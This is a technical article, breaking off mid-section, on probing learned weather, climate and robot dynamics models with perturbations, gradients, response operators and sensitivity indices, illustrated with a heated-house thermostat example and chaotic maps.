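# Interpreting learned dynamical models by perturbation and intervention

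## Learned dynamical models and four ways to question them

A learned dynamical model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts how a system will change over time. Researchers train it on recordings of the system, such as decades of weather maps or the sensor readings of a walking robot, rather than writing the laws of motion into it. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions come close to the recordings.

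Such a model may predict very well without explaining anything, because researchers cannot read what it has learned directly from its weights. They therefore experiment on it. They change an input, an outside influence or something inside the model, let it run, and compare the result with an unchanged run. Unlike a laboratory specimen, the model can be restarted from exactly the same condition any number of times. Determining whether the results also apply to the real system, such as the weather or a robot, is a separate and harder problem.

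### States, steps and rollouts

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, and a trajectory is a sequence of states. Most learned dynamical models advance one step at a time:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, u(t) stands for external inputs that the model does not predict, and f is the one-step map, the function that training has to find. To predict further ahead, the program applies f to its own output, which gives x(t+2), x(t+3) and so on. A trajectory made this way is called a rollout. An error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

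The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.1.0, which ECMWF has since replaced with a second version. The state in version 1.1.0 includes wind, temperature and humidity at 13 pressure levels, along with surface quantities such as soil moisture, on a global grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree. The network takes in two snapshots, from six hours ago and now, which together count as x(t) in the formula, and returns the weather six hours ahead. The outside inputs u(t) include incoming sunlight, the time of day and the shape of the terrain. The model predicts rain but does not feed it back as an input. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 steps and takes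 about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

For a two-legged robot, the state can be much smaller. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose state has 18 numbers: three for how fast the body is turning, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, and twelve for the angles and speeds of six joints. The input u(t) is the action, the command that the robot's controller sends to the joints. The network predicts from the last 16 steps. The researchers trained it in simulation and then adjusted it with recordings from the real robot, so that they could train the controller inside the model for conditions such as an oiled floor or a load of up to 80% of the robot's own weight. They recorded the robot under several controllers because, they warn, data from a single one cover only a narrow region of states and actions, and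 outside it the model's predictions become "plausible-but-wrong". This limit also matters for experiments on learned models, which often push a model towards states that the recordings hardly cover.

An emulator is a learned model used in place of the real system or a simulator that needs more computation. The robot model is one, because the controller practises on it instead of on the hardware. In physics and engineering, the usual motive is speed. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, notes that engineers have long had other ways to reduce a simulation's computation, such as simplifying its equations or stopping its calculations early, and that neural emulators mostly learn from the conventional simulator's output. Such an emulator approximates a simulator that itself approximates the real system, but its errors need not simply add to the simulator's.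 Köhler analyses cases in which the emulator is more accurate than the solver that produced its training data.

Many networks compute with an internal vector, the latent state, rather than directly with the recorded variables. An encoder produces this vector from the input, further layers compute with it, and a decoder translates the result back into variables such as temperatures or joint angles. In AIFS, the encoder maps the weather from the fine grid to a coarser hidden grid of 40,320 points, where 16 layers do most of the computation. Other models carry the latent state forward from step to step. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes this as z(t) = φ(h(t)), where h(t) is the whole history of observations and actions so far and φ is the encoder; the model then predicts z(t+1) from z(t) and the next action. A latent state can thus retain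 information missing from the current observation, such as an object that has just moved behind another, but its coordinates are not labeled with what they represent.

### Models one can read and models one cannot

Some learned models are explicit, meaning that training ends in an equation. The review by Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, illustrates this with a textbook system of prey x₁ and predators x₂:

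dx₁/dt = 1.5 x₁ − x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −3 x₂ + 0.5 x₁x₂

A method called SINDy takes noisy trajectories of the two populations and a library of candidate terms, and searches for a short combination of terms that fits the trajectories. It recovers these equations fairly well, but the coefficients are generally too low because the penalty that keeps the equation short also shrinks them. A biologist can inspect the result and dispute individual terms, such as −x₁x₂, which means that prey die in proportion to how often the two species meet. Most methods in this family can handle at most about ten variables, far fewer than a global weather map has.

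A black box, at the other extreme, is a model that people use only by feeding it inputs and collecting outputs. Anyone can inspect a neural network's weights, but Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* why this does not help much. They start from a linear formula, 10.46 + 0.77x, that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from x, their grade in Portuguese minus the average. Here 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the gain in mathematics that goes with one extra point in Portuguese. A three-layer network given all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. However, a large weight in that network may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. The network as a whole may represent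 the pupils, but its parts do not correspond to parts of what it models.

Implicit models lie in between. Training yields a set of features and a rule that moves them forward in time, so the model represents the dynamics through its features rather than through an equation in familiar quantities. Dynamic mode decomposition is a simple example. It takes a series of snapshots as the columns of a matrix X and the same series shifted by one step as the columns of Y, then uses least squares to find the matrix A for which AX is closest to Y. The eigenvectors of A are spatial patterns, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. Neural networks with a latent state do something similar, with nonlinear relations in place of linear ones. Whether a model is implicit or a black box depends partly on how it is used. AIFS is a black box to a forecaster who downloads its maps, but an implicit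 model to a researcher who works on its hidden grid.

### Four routes

Where no readable equation is available, Camps-Valls and colleagues recommend intervention or sensitivity analysis. Section 3.3.2 of their review lists four ways to go about it:

1. Make small perturbations, nudging the model slightly away from states that occur in reality and observing which outputs respond.
2. Intervene on exogenous variables, which act on the system without being acted on by it, such as wind or sunlight in a climate model.
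3. Build a library of trajectories under many different conditions and pick out those that match the intervention of interest.
4. Edit the latent state and decode the edit back into ordinary variables, so that the altered state remains one the system could plausibly pass through.

They add that one can study the learned law itself, for example by asking how distorting its eigenvalues would affect the system's stability.

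The review gives the whole list in one sentence, in a passage on research opportunities, without procedures or conditions for success. The reviewers make a modest claim for small perturbations, which they put under the heading "ignore or simplify the problem", and a more generous one for intervening on exogenous variables, which they call equivalent to collecting more data. That is true of experiments on the real system, but more runs of a trained model only produce more samples of the model, with no new evidence about the system. The reviewers also call tests of a model under intervention the rarest form of validation, because such tests require a lot of computation and are hard to design.

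### What the model computes and how the system works

All four routes can serve two purposes, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A researcher may want to know what the model computes, such as how much more rain a network predicts when soil moisture in its input rises by a tenth. Experiments on the model alone can answer this, and anyone with a copy can repeat them. Or the researcher may want to know how the real system works, such as whether wetter soil brings more rain. This question concerns the system's mechanism, the dependencies that determine how it responds when someone changes one part and lets the rest run. Using the model to answer it requires assuming that the model responds to the change as the system does, and experiments on the model alone cannot establish that.

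Freiesleben and colleagues call the two purposes model audit and scientific inference, and criticize the literature for often conflating them. Researchers who work on particular models make the same distinction. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's gradients describe the learned forecasting function and may not describe the physical system. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) strengthened and weakened internal features of Google DeepMind's model GraphCast, and they claim causal effects only within GraphCast's own computation. According to Kim, the general reason for the distinction is that a model trained only to predict observed transitions can learn which events occur together without learning what would follow from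 a different action, unless its makers add assumptions or data from actual interventions.

The example of soil and rain comes from the first operational version of AIFS, which ECMWF put into service in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2026), it performed very well at first, but then blobs of rain began to appear on the forecast maps far from any weather system. Staff named the fault "Rain Pox". ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that the spots stayed in the same places, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, and could persist for days under a cloudless high. The excess was usually a millimetre or two a day but could reach 25. The trigger was a change in the soil moisture values that ECMWF's physics-based system supplies as a starting point. AIFS had learned a link between soil moisture and rain that has no basis in physics, and the new values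 exposed it.

An experiment on that version of AIFS would have found the link. The result would have been right as an audit of the network, which did compute rain from soil moisture in that way, but wrong as a claim about the weather. ECMWF cut soil moisture's contribution to the training target by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The spots disappeared, yet the new model's forecasting skill was equivalent to the old one's, so two models may score alike and respond differently to the same change. In a milder case, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the current version correctly forms the Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics, where version 1.1 did not, but that this improvement did not translate directly into better verification scores.

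### A heated house

With the atmosphere it is hard to say what the right response would have been. It helps to have a system small enough to know completely, and a house with one room will do. Let T be the room's deviation from its usual temperature, O the deviation of the outdoor temperature from its usual value, both in degrees, and w the heating beyond the usual amount. One step might be an hour. The house obeys

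T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 0.2 O(t) + w(t)

The term 0.8 T(t) is the four fifths of its deviation that the room keeps from one step to the next. The term 0.2 O(t) is the effect of the outdoor temperature through the walls, a fifth of the outdoor deviation per step. The extra heating w(t) is measured by its effect on the room, so w = 1 warms it by one degree within a step, and a negative w means less heat than usual. If w stays at zero and O stays constant, T drifts towards O, since the equation leaves T unchanged only when T = O.

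The house also has a thermostat, which measures the outdoor temperature and sets

w(t) = −0.1 O(t)

When it is colder than usual outside, it adds heat. Put this into the first equation, and the outdoor terms combine to 0.2 O(t) − 0.1 O(t), so any record made while the thermostat is running obeys

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 0.1 O(t)

Suppose the room starts at its usual temperature, T(0) = 0, and a cold spell holds the outdoor air ten degrees below normal, O = −10. The thermostat responds with w = +1. After one step

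T(1) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) + 1 = −1

and after two

T(2) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) + 1 = −1.8

The shorter equation gives the same values, 0.1 × (−10) = −1 for the first step and −0.8 − 1 = −1.8 for the second. A model with only T and O as inputs could therefore learn the coefficients 0.8 and 0.1 and predict the record without error.

This thermostat cancels only half the weather's effect. A perfect one would set w = −0.2 O and cancel all of it, a case economists call Friedman's thermostat. As *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes, the furnace and the outdoor temperature would then move in opposite directions, and the indoor temperature would be uncorrelated with either, although both affect it. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems in general produce such patterns, and that the patterns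 persist when the systems' parameters change. Living things and societies are full of control systems, so the example matters beyond thermostats.

The house example also illustrates three terms from causal analysis. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, someone intervenes on the heating by disconnecting the thermostat and fixing w at zero, whatever the weather. The rest of the house is unchanged, so the room still loses heat through its walls at the old rate. This differs from observing an hour in which w happened to be zero, because in the record such an hour also has ordinary weather.

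An exogenous variable affects the system, is not affected by it, and shares no hidden cause with it. The outdoor temperature is exogenous because the room's effect on it is negligible. It would not be exogenous if strong sunshine heated both the outdoor air and, through the windows, the room, but the equations for this house do not include sunshine. The extra heating w is not exogenous while the thermostat runs, because it varies with the weather.

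A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. O confounds the effect of heating on the room because it acts on w through the thermostat and on T through the walls. If the cold spell lasts, the room settles at T = −5 with w = +1. In a warm spell of the same size, it settles at T = +5 with w = −1. Someone who saw only the T and w columns of the record would conclude that heating cools the room, although w has a coefficient of plus one in the equation.

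Networks trained on data from real buildings have made mistakes of this kind. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) compares predictions for one zone of a building with the heating on, with the cooling on, and with neither. Two of the networks, one of them an LSTM (a standard recurrent network), predicted almost the same temperatures in all three cases, and sometimes lower ones with the heating on. A third model's predictions differed more between the cases, but it often predicted a warmer room under cooling than under heating. The paper attributes these errors to shortcut learning, in which a network fits the data well without learning the underlying physics. Data recorded under thermostat control make such a shortcut available.

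## Small perturbations, gradients and average responses

Small perturbations can expose shortcuts like those of the building networks. Researchers can nudge each input in turn, keeping the nudge small enough that the response is proportional to it. The calculation takes little compute even for very large models, but in a chaotic system the result can become useless within a few dozen steps.

### Local sensitivity

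To compare responses, researchers choose one number, J, such as tomorrow's rainfall in one town or the average error of a forecast over Europe. J depends on the last state of a rollout, which depends on the starting state x(0). The local sensitivity dJ/dx(0), also known as the gradient, has one entry for each starting variable. Each entry is the change in J per unit change in that variable, in the limit of a very small change, with the other starting variables held fixed.

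In the heated house, let J be the room's temperature after ten steps, T(10). If T(0) is raised by one degree while the weather and heating stay the same, the extra warmth shrinks to 0.8 degrees after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.8^10, or about 0.107, after ten. The sensitivity of J to T(0) is therefore about 0.107. Because the house's temperature dynamics are linear, the sensitivity is the same for a change of any size.

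Without such a formula, one can use finite differences: run the model from x(0), run it again with one variable raised by a small amount ε, and divide the difference in J by ε. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains that the model's curvature distorts the estimate if ε is large, while rounding errors dominate if ε is tiny, because the computer is subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Perturbing the variable both up and down makes the error proportional to ε² instead of ε, but takes two runs per input instead of one. The number of runs is the greater obstacle. ConvCastNet, the weather model in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025), has a fairly coarse grid of three degrees, yet each forecast starts from 655,200 numbers.

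### All inputs in one backward pass

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, delivers all the entries at once. Close to a given trajectory, a small change in the state turns into the next one by a matrix multiplication:

δx(t+1) = D(t) δx(t)

D(t) is the Jacobian of the one-step map, a table of how much each variable at time t+1 changes per unit change in each variable at time t. Over n steps the tables multiply, so

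dJ/dx(0) = g D(n−1) … D(1) D(0)

where g is the row of sensitivities of J to the final state x(n). Working through this product from the right means following one nudge forwards in time, and then starting again for the next input. Backpropagation works from the left:

1. Run the model forwards from x(0) to x(n) and store the intermediate results.
2. Set a(n) = g.
3. Compute a(n−1) = a(n) D(n−1), the sensitivity of J to the state one step before the end.
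4. Continue back to a(0), which is dJ/dx(0).

Each a(t) is a single row of numbers, so the program never has to compute the full product of matrices. It handles the network's individual operations within each step in the same way. Weather scientists call this kind of backward computation an adjoint, and for physics-based models they have often had to derive and program it by hand.

The pass also computes the sensitivities to outside inputs. For T(10) in the house, a(10) = 1, a(9) = 0.8 and so on down to a(0) = 0.107. The outdoor temperature O(9) enters T(10) with the coefficient 0.2, so the sensitivity to O(9) is 0.2. The sensitivity to O(8) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and to O(0) only 0.027. A network trained while the thermostat was running would have learned the coefficient 0.1 and would return half of each of these outdoor sensitivities, which is correct for a house with a working thermostat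 but not for the walls alone.

According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a gradient this way always takes less than six times as many operations as computing J, and typically two to three times as many, however many inputs there are. In a timing test on a formula with 50 variables, backpropagation took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, and finite differences took about 29 times as long. Backpropagation uses extra memory because its first step stores results that the later steps need. Programs can save memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest.

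Perkan and colleagues used backpropagation to find which parts of the initial weather most affect ConvCastNet's forecast errors in the middle latitudes. The tropics had a negligible influence. They then checked this with a cruder experiment, pulling the model's tropical fields towards the recorded weather during the forecast. Middle-latitude forecasts hardly improved, whereas doing the same to the stratosphere or the lowest layer of air helped substantially. The two experiments support each other as evidence about ConvCastNet, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that weather forecasting in general needs a better representation of the stratosphere.

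### What chaos does to gradients

In the house a nudge dies away. In a chaotic system it grows, and a one-line formula is enough to show how:

x → 4x(1−x)

with x between 0 and 1. Write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so every step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. For x itself, the growth is uneven. The slope of the map is 4 − 8x, and from x = 0.3 the first three slopes are 1.6, −2.72 and −0.30. A tiny nudge is thus only 1.3 times its original size after three steps, but two steps later it is almost 20 times as large. On average the error doubles at each step. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so a nudge of one millionth reaches order one, the whole range of x, after about 20 steps.

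The standard measure of this growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth per step of the product of Jacobians. It is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the house and ln 2 = 0.69 for the map. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) studied recurrent networks, which carry a latent state from step to step. They proved in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that the Jacobian product shrinks exponentially if the network settles into a stable state or a repeating cycle, and explodes along almost every trajectory if the network's dynamics are chaotic. A recurrent network that correctly models a chaotic system must therefore have exploding gradients. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) demonstrates the same explosion in a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change instead of the next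 state.

After 40 steps, the slope of x(40) with respect to x(0) is typically around a trillion. Multiplying it by a nudge of one millionth gives a predicted change of a million in a quantity that must stay between 0 and 1. *Variational optimization and data assimilation in chaotic time-delayed systems* (2020) shows this mismatch in a chaotic model of sound waves, where the actual difference between two runs grew exponentially and then levelled off, while the gradients kept growing without limit. The slope is still the correct derivative, but it describes only nudges far too small to be of practical interest. How long it remains useful depends on the Lyapunov time, which is one divided by the Lyapunov exponent and is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that even a perfect model of a chaotic system has a finite forecast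 horizon.

Averaging gradients over many runs does not solve the problem. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, tried this with a simulated walking robot whose controller acted partly at random. The robot's average performance varied smoothly with the controller's settings, but the spread of the individual gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging N gradients reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed soon becomes too large to be feasible. Comparing the outputs of slightly perturbed runs, without computing any derivatives, can then estimate the same gradient more accurately, though this works poorly when there are many inputs.

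### The response operator

Climate scientists usually want to know how the average weather changes, rather than how one storm 40 days from now depends on a breeze today. Averages can respond smoothly to a small perturbation even where single trajectories do not. The response operator's entry R_kj(t) is the average change in variable k, t steps after a small impulse to variable j, divided by the size of the impulse.

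Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, estimates the average response from pairs of runs. He runs the emulator for a long time, discards the beginning and draws many starting states from the rest. He then runs the emulator twice from each state, once with the state unchanged and once with variable j raised by a hundredth of its standard deviation. At every later time, he averages variable k over the perturbed runs, subtracts its average over the unperturbed runs and divides by the size of the perturbation.

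Chaos still increases the number of runs needed. Once the two runs of a pair have fully diverged, they differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.01 gives 140, and averaging over 100,000 pairs leaves noise of about 0.45, which can hide a real response. With a million pairs, the noise is still 0.14. Falasca used 100,000 pairs for a small test system and a million for an emulator of sea temperatures and radiation. That many runs are feasible for a reduced model with 21 variables but not for a full climate model.

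The operator also predicts the response to a lasting push, provided the push is small. One treats the forcing f_j as a series of impulses and adds up what remains of each, an operation known as convolution:

change in the average of x_k at time t = Σ_j ∫ R_kj(τ) f_j(t−τ) dτ

The integral runs over all delays τ from 0 to t, and becomes a sum when time advances in steps. In the house, R(n) = 0.8^n. If someone leaves on a small heater that adds half a degree per step, the room is warmer by 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8^9), or 2.23 degrees, after ten steps, and it eventually settles 2.5 degrees higher.

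The response after a single step equals the average of the corresponding entry of the Jacobian, so a nonzero response shows that variable j directly influences variable k. A zero response does not rule out direct influence, because positive and negative values of the entry can cancel. In the map x → 4x(1−x), x completely determines the next value, but the slope 4 − 8x is positive half the time and negative half the time, and its average is exactly zero. Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, acknowledge such cancellations but expect them to be rare in systems like the climate, which lack exact symmetries.

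### Responses from unperturbed data

Nobody can nudge the real climate 100,000 times, but under certain conditions the fluctuation-dissipation theorem gives the response operator from a record of the unperturbed system. The method imitates a nudge by giving some recorded states more weight than others.

Let ρ(x) be the density of states in the record, high where the system spends much of its time. Raising variable j by δ in every state shifts this density sideways. To first order, the shifted density is ρ(x) multiplied by 1 − δ s_j(x), where s_j is the derivative of ln ρ with respect to variable j, known as the score. Averaging over nudged states is therefore the same as averaging over the original ones with these weights. Subtract the ordinary average, divide by δ, and the result is

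R_kj(t) = −⟨x_k(t) s_j(x(0))⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the record. The difficulty lies in finding the score. If the density is Gaussian, the formula simplifies to R(t) = C(t) C⁻¹, with C the covariance matrix of the variables and C(t) the covariance between their values t steps apart. Climate scientists often use the Gaussian score for data that are only roughly Gaussian. As *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (2025) explains, they still take the average over the actual data, so the approximation affects only the score. With enough data, a neural network can learn the score instead. On a six-variable model of the atmosphere, Falasca and Zanna used such a network to predict how both averages and variances would respond, and direct perturbation of the model confirmed the predictions closely.

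The theorem assumes that the system's statistics are stable over time, that the density is smooth, that the nudge is small and that the recorded variables are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state. The last assumption can fail in the house example. If the outdoor temperature O varies independently from step to step, the covariance between T now and T one step later, divided by the variance of T, is 0.8, the correct response. If half of each outdoor deviation carries over to the next step, the same ratio rises to 0.93. The outdoor temperature is then a confounder, because a warm room tends to coincide with warm weather, which keeps warming the room. Adding O to the recorded variables restores the correct value of 0.8.

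For the climate, *A fluctuation-dissipation theorem perspective on radiative responses to temperature perturbations* (2024) tries to satisfy the assumptions by using averages over large regions and a limited range of time scales. Short records remain a problem because the statistical error grows rapidly with the delay t, so Falasca and Zanna place most trust in average responses over short times. *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016) raises a more basic concern. In some systems the average does not respond smoothly even to tiny changes, and someone with only a finite record of the unperturbed system may apply the formula without knowing that no linear response exists.

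### Sensitivity over a whole range of inputs

A gradient describes the model at one state, and a response operator describes how it responds to small perturbations. Sobol indices divide the variance of an output Y among its inputs, over the full range in which the inputs vary. The first-order index of an input X_i is the share of the variance that X_i accounts for by itself, Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y). The total index also includes all of X_i's interactions with other inputs. It is the average variance that remains when all inputs except X_i are fixed, divided by Var(Y).

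Take Y = X1 + X1·X2, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. Since Y = X1(1 + X2), its variance is 1 × 2 = 2.

- If only X1 is known, the expected value of Y is X1, which has variance 1. The first-order index of X1 is 1/2 = 0.5.
- If only X2 is known, the expected value of Y is always 0. The first-order index of X2 is 0.
- With X2 fixed, the variance of Y is (1 + X2)², which averages 2. The total index of X1 is 2/2 = 1.
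- With X1 fixed, the variance of Y is X1², which averages 1. The total index of X2 is 1/2 = 0.5.

X2 therefore contributes no variance alone, but its interaction with X1 accounts for half of the variance. The gradient at the origin does not show this interaction, because the sensitivity to X2 equals X1, which is zero there.

The calculation relies on the inputs being independent. Suppose instead that Y equals X1, and that X2, which does not appear in the formula, follows a joint normal distribution with X1 and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Knowing X2 now helps to predict Y, so its first-order index is 0.8², or 0.64. The total index of X1 drops to 0.36, because X2 already accounts for much of the variance in X1. The indices no longer separate the inputs the model uses from those that only vary with them. Drawing the inputs independently would make the calculation valid again, but the draws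 would include cold spells with the heating turned down. A network trained on the record of the house has learned nothing about these, because extra heating always accompanies cold weather in that record.

### Sensitivities and attributions on the Lorenz system

Many popular tools for explaining neural networks compute attributions, which divide a prediction among its inputs, rather than sensitivities. In the house example, the sensitivity of T(10) to O(9) is 0.2 in any weather, but the attribution to O(9) is −2 degrees if O(9) was ten degrees colder than usual and zero if it was at its usual value. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, which here is the usual temperature.

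In August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared seven such methods on a system whose equations they knew. Lorenz-63 is a chaotic system of three variables, derived from a model of convection, whose trajectories circle one of two lobes and now and then cross to the other. The researchers trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The methods fell into three families:

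- Saliency is the plain gradient.
- Input×Gradient multiplies each sensitivity by the value of its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), tested with three different rules, passes the prediction back through the network in shares. The baseline is built into these methods.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline that the user chooses. SHAP switches inputs from their baseline to their actual values in every possible combination and averages the effect of each.

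For each family, the researchers computed a matching reference directly from the Lorenz equations, without the network. Every method except one LRP rule, which discards negative contributions, agreed well with its family's reference, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the sizes of the scores. Correlations with another family's reference were only 0.19 to 0.33. Two explanations of the same forecast can differ greatly and both be correct, because they measure different things. SHAP also shares the weakness of Sobol indices, because it mixes baseline and actual values and so produces states that the Lorenz system never visits.

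The comparison also bears on whether a good forecast implies correct sensitivities. The network's forecasts were worse between the lobes, where a small nudge can decide which way the trajectory goes, but its explanations were closer to the references there than on the lobes. Higgs and colleagues reason that errors hardly grow on the lobes, so a network with the wrong sensitivities can still forecast well there. Part of the pattern may come from their measure, which compares only the directions of the true and learned responses. Between the lobes, one direction dominates the true response, and a rough approximation can line up with it more easily. The link between forecast error and position was also fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

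### Gradients through generative flow models

Some newer climate models produce a state by gradually transforming random noise. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, worked with one called Climate in a Bottle (cBottle). It takes a map of sea surface temperatures c, the date, the time of day and a random vector, and returns 45 atmospheric variables on a grid of about 100 kilometres. A network u sets the direction in which the noisy state X moves at each noise level t, so t here has nothing to do with the time of day. One sample requires many successive calls to the network, too long a chain for ordinary backpropagation. The researchers instead solve three equations together, from the finished sample at t = 0 back to pure noise:

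dX/dt = u(X, t, c)

da/dt = −a ∂u/∂X

dw/dt = −a ∂u/∂c

The row a starts as the sensitivity of J to the finished sample and has the same role as a(t) in backpropagation. The row w starts at zero, adds up the influence of the sea temperatures at every noise level, and ends as dJ/dc. For the Earth's radiation balance, this calculation takes hours on a graphics processor, whereas the usual method of warming one patch of ocean at a time in a physical climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer.

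The team first checked the gradients against the model's own outputs. They chose the sunlight reflected from a small area of the North Atlantic as J, held the random vector fixed and followed J over two months. The predicted changes in J differed from the changes in cBottle's output by 0.76 watts per square metre (root mean square). They then averaged the sensitivity of the global radiation balance over 2,536 sea temperature maps from 1971 to 2020. In the Pacific, this sensitivity was 10 to 100 times larger than in the physical climate models. Dobra and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between the inputs. Sea temperatures follow the seasons, so if cBottle relies heavily on the date, a derivative that holds the date fixed leaves out part of the effect. The first check could not have revealed the mismatch with the physical models because it compared the gradients only with cBottle's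 own outputs.

### Conditions for a usable gradient

Computing gradients requires a differentiable model, preferably a smooth one. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which is zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. Falasca obtained noisier responses with ReLU than with a smooth alternative. For a program with abrupt switches, finite differences may be the only option.

The nudge has to be small enough for the response to stay proportional to it. At x = 0.3, the slope of the chaotic map is 1.6, so the linear estimate for a nudge of 0.1 is 0.16, but the map's output changes by 0.12. With a nudge of 0.001, the estimate is off by 0.25%. A simple test is to halve the nudge and check whether the response halves too.

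The horizon has to be short, and smaller nudges extend it very little. In the same map, the effect of a nudge of one millionth typically stays below 0.01 for about 13 steps. Making the nudge 10,000 times smaller adds only another 13 steps.

Finally, the model has to behave reliably when started from the nudged state. Falasca and Zanna trained three emulators of their six-variable atmospheric model to similarly small errors. Without perturbation, all three ran stably for ten million steps and reproduced the original model's statistics. After a small impulse, the emulator without physical constraints became unstable. The other two, whose nonlinear part could neither create nor destroy energy, stayed stable and responded much as the original did.

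## Whether accurate forecasters respond correctly to perturbations

Those three emulators had similarly small forecast errors, yet one of them failed after a small push. Forecast skill is nevertheless the usual reason for trusting a model's sensitivities. The argument goes:

1. The model forecasts well, even on recordings that were not part of its training.
2. So it has learned the system's dynamics.
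3. So its sensitivities show what physically depends on what.

Forecast skill is easy to check. Whether a learned model also responds correctly to perturbations depends on its sensitivity fidelity, or how closely its sensitivities match those of the system it models. Measuring this requires knowing the system's own sensitivities, or at least having a good substitute for them.

### What training leaves open

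Training compares predicted states with recorded states and never compares slopes. As Chen and colleagues point out, it therefore constrains the Jacobian, the table of slopes behind every sensitivity, only indirectly. The heated house shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a network receives the room temperature T, the outdoor temperature O and the extra heating w. The thermostat always sets w = −0.1 O, so every formula of the form

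T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + (0.1 + 0.1d) O(t) + d w(t)

predicts the record perfectly, whatever the number d. With d = 1 this is the true equation. With d = 0 the heating has no effect, and with d = −1 it cools the room. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, but the sensitivity to heating is 1, 0 or −1.

The house data have a gap because heating and weather never vary separately. A model's slopes can also be wrong where the data have no gaps. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to the map x → 4x(1−x) changes no prediction by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by as much as 1 in either direction. Near x = 0.3, where the true slope is about 1.6, the model's slope ranges from 0.6 to 2.6. In a chaotic system like this one, the small error would grow and spoil the later steps of a rollout, so testing long forecasts offers some protection against wrong slopes. Where errors die away or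 hardly grow, as on the lobes of the Lorenz system, a wrong slope barely affects the forecast.

### The convection benchmark

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues measured sensitivity fidelity on Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid between a warm plate below and a cold plate above. Warm plumes rise and cold ones sink, forming rolls. The researchers simulated a two-dimensional layer, three times as wide as it is high, on a 128 by 64 grid. Each simulation started from fluid at rest with a small random temperature disturbance. They used 50 trajectories for training and 20 for testing.

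They trained four networks to predict temperature and velocity one step ahead. FNO and AFNO use Fourier waves to combine information from across the fluid layer. The Swin Transformer uses attention, a way of weighting information from different places, within small windows that shift from one network layer to the next. IFactFormer-RB applies attention along one axis of the grid at a time. All four had the same data, loss function and training schedule.

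All the networks forecast well. Over a rollout of 100 steps, each network's error stayed below about 0.12, where error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true states divided by the size of the true state. IFactFormer-RB was the most accurate, with an error that stayed below 0.06, followed by the Swin Transformer, AFNO and FNO.

To compute sensitivities, the researchers chose J to be the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. They computed the reference sensitivities with an adjoint of the simulator that produced the training data. This matters because earlier comparisons used a physics-based model whose grid, variables or starting data differed from the network's, and any of these differences could explain a mismatch. In the example they show, the adjoint's temperature sensitivity begins as a long band to one side of the target, along the flank of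 a plume that later drifts into it. The band shrinks towards the target as the target time approaches.

Two measures compare a network's sensitivity field ĝ with the adjoint's field g:

relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

cosine similarity = ⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

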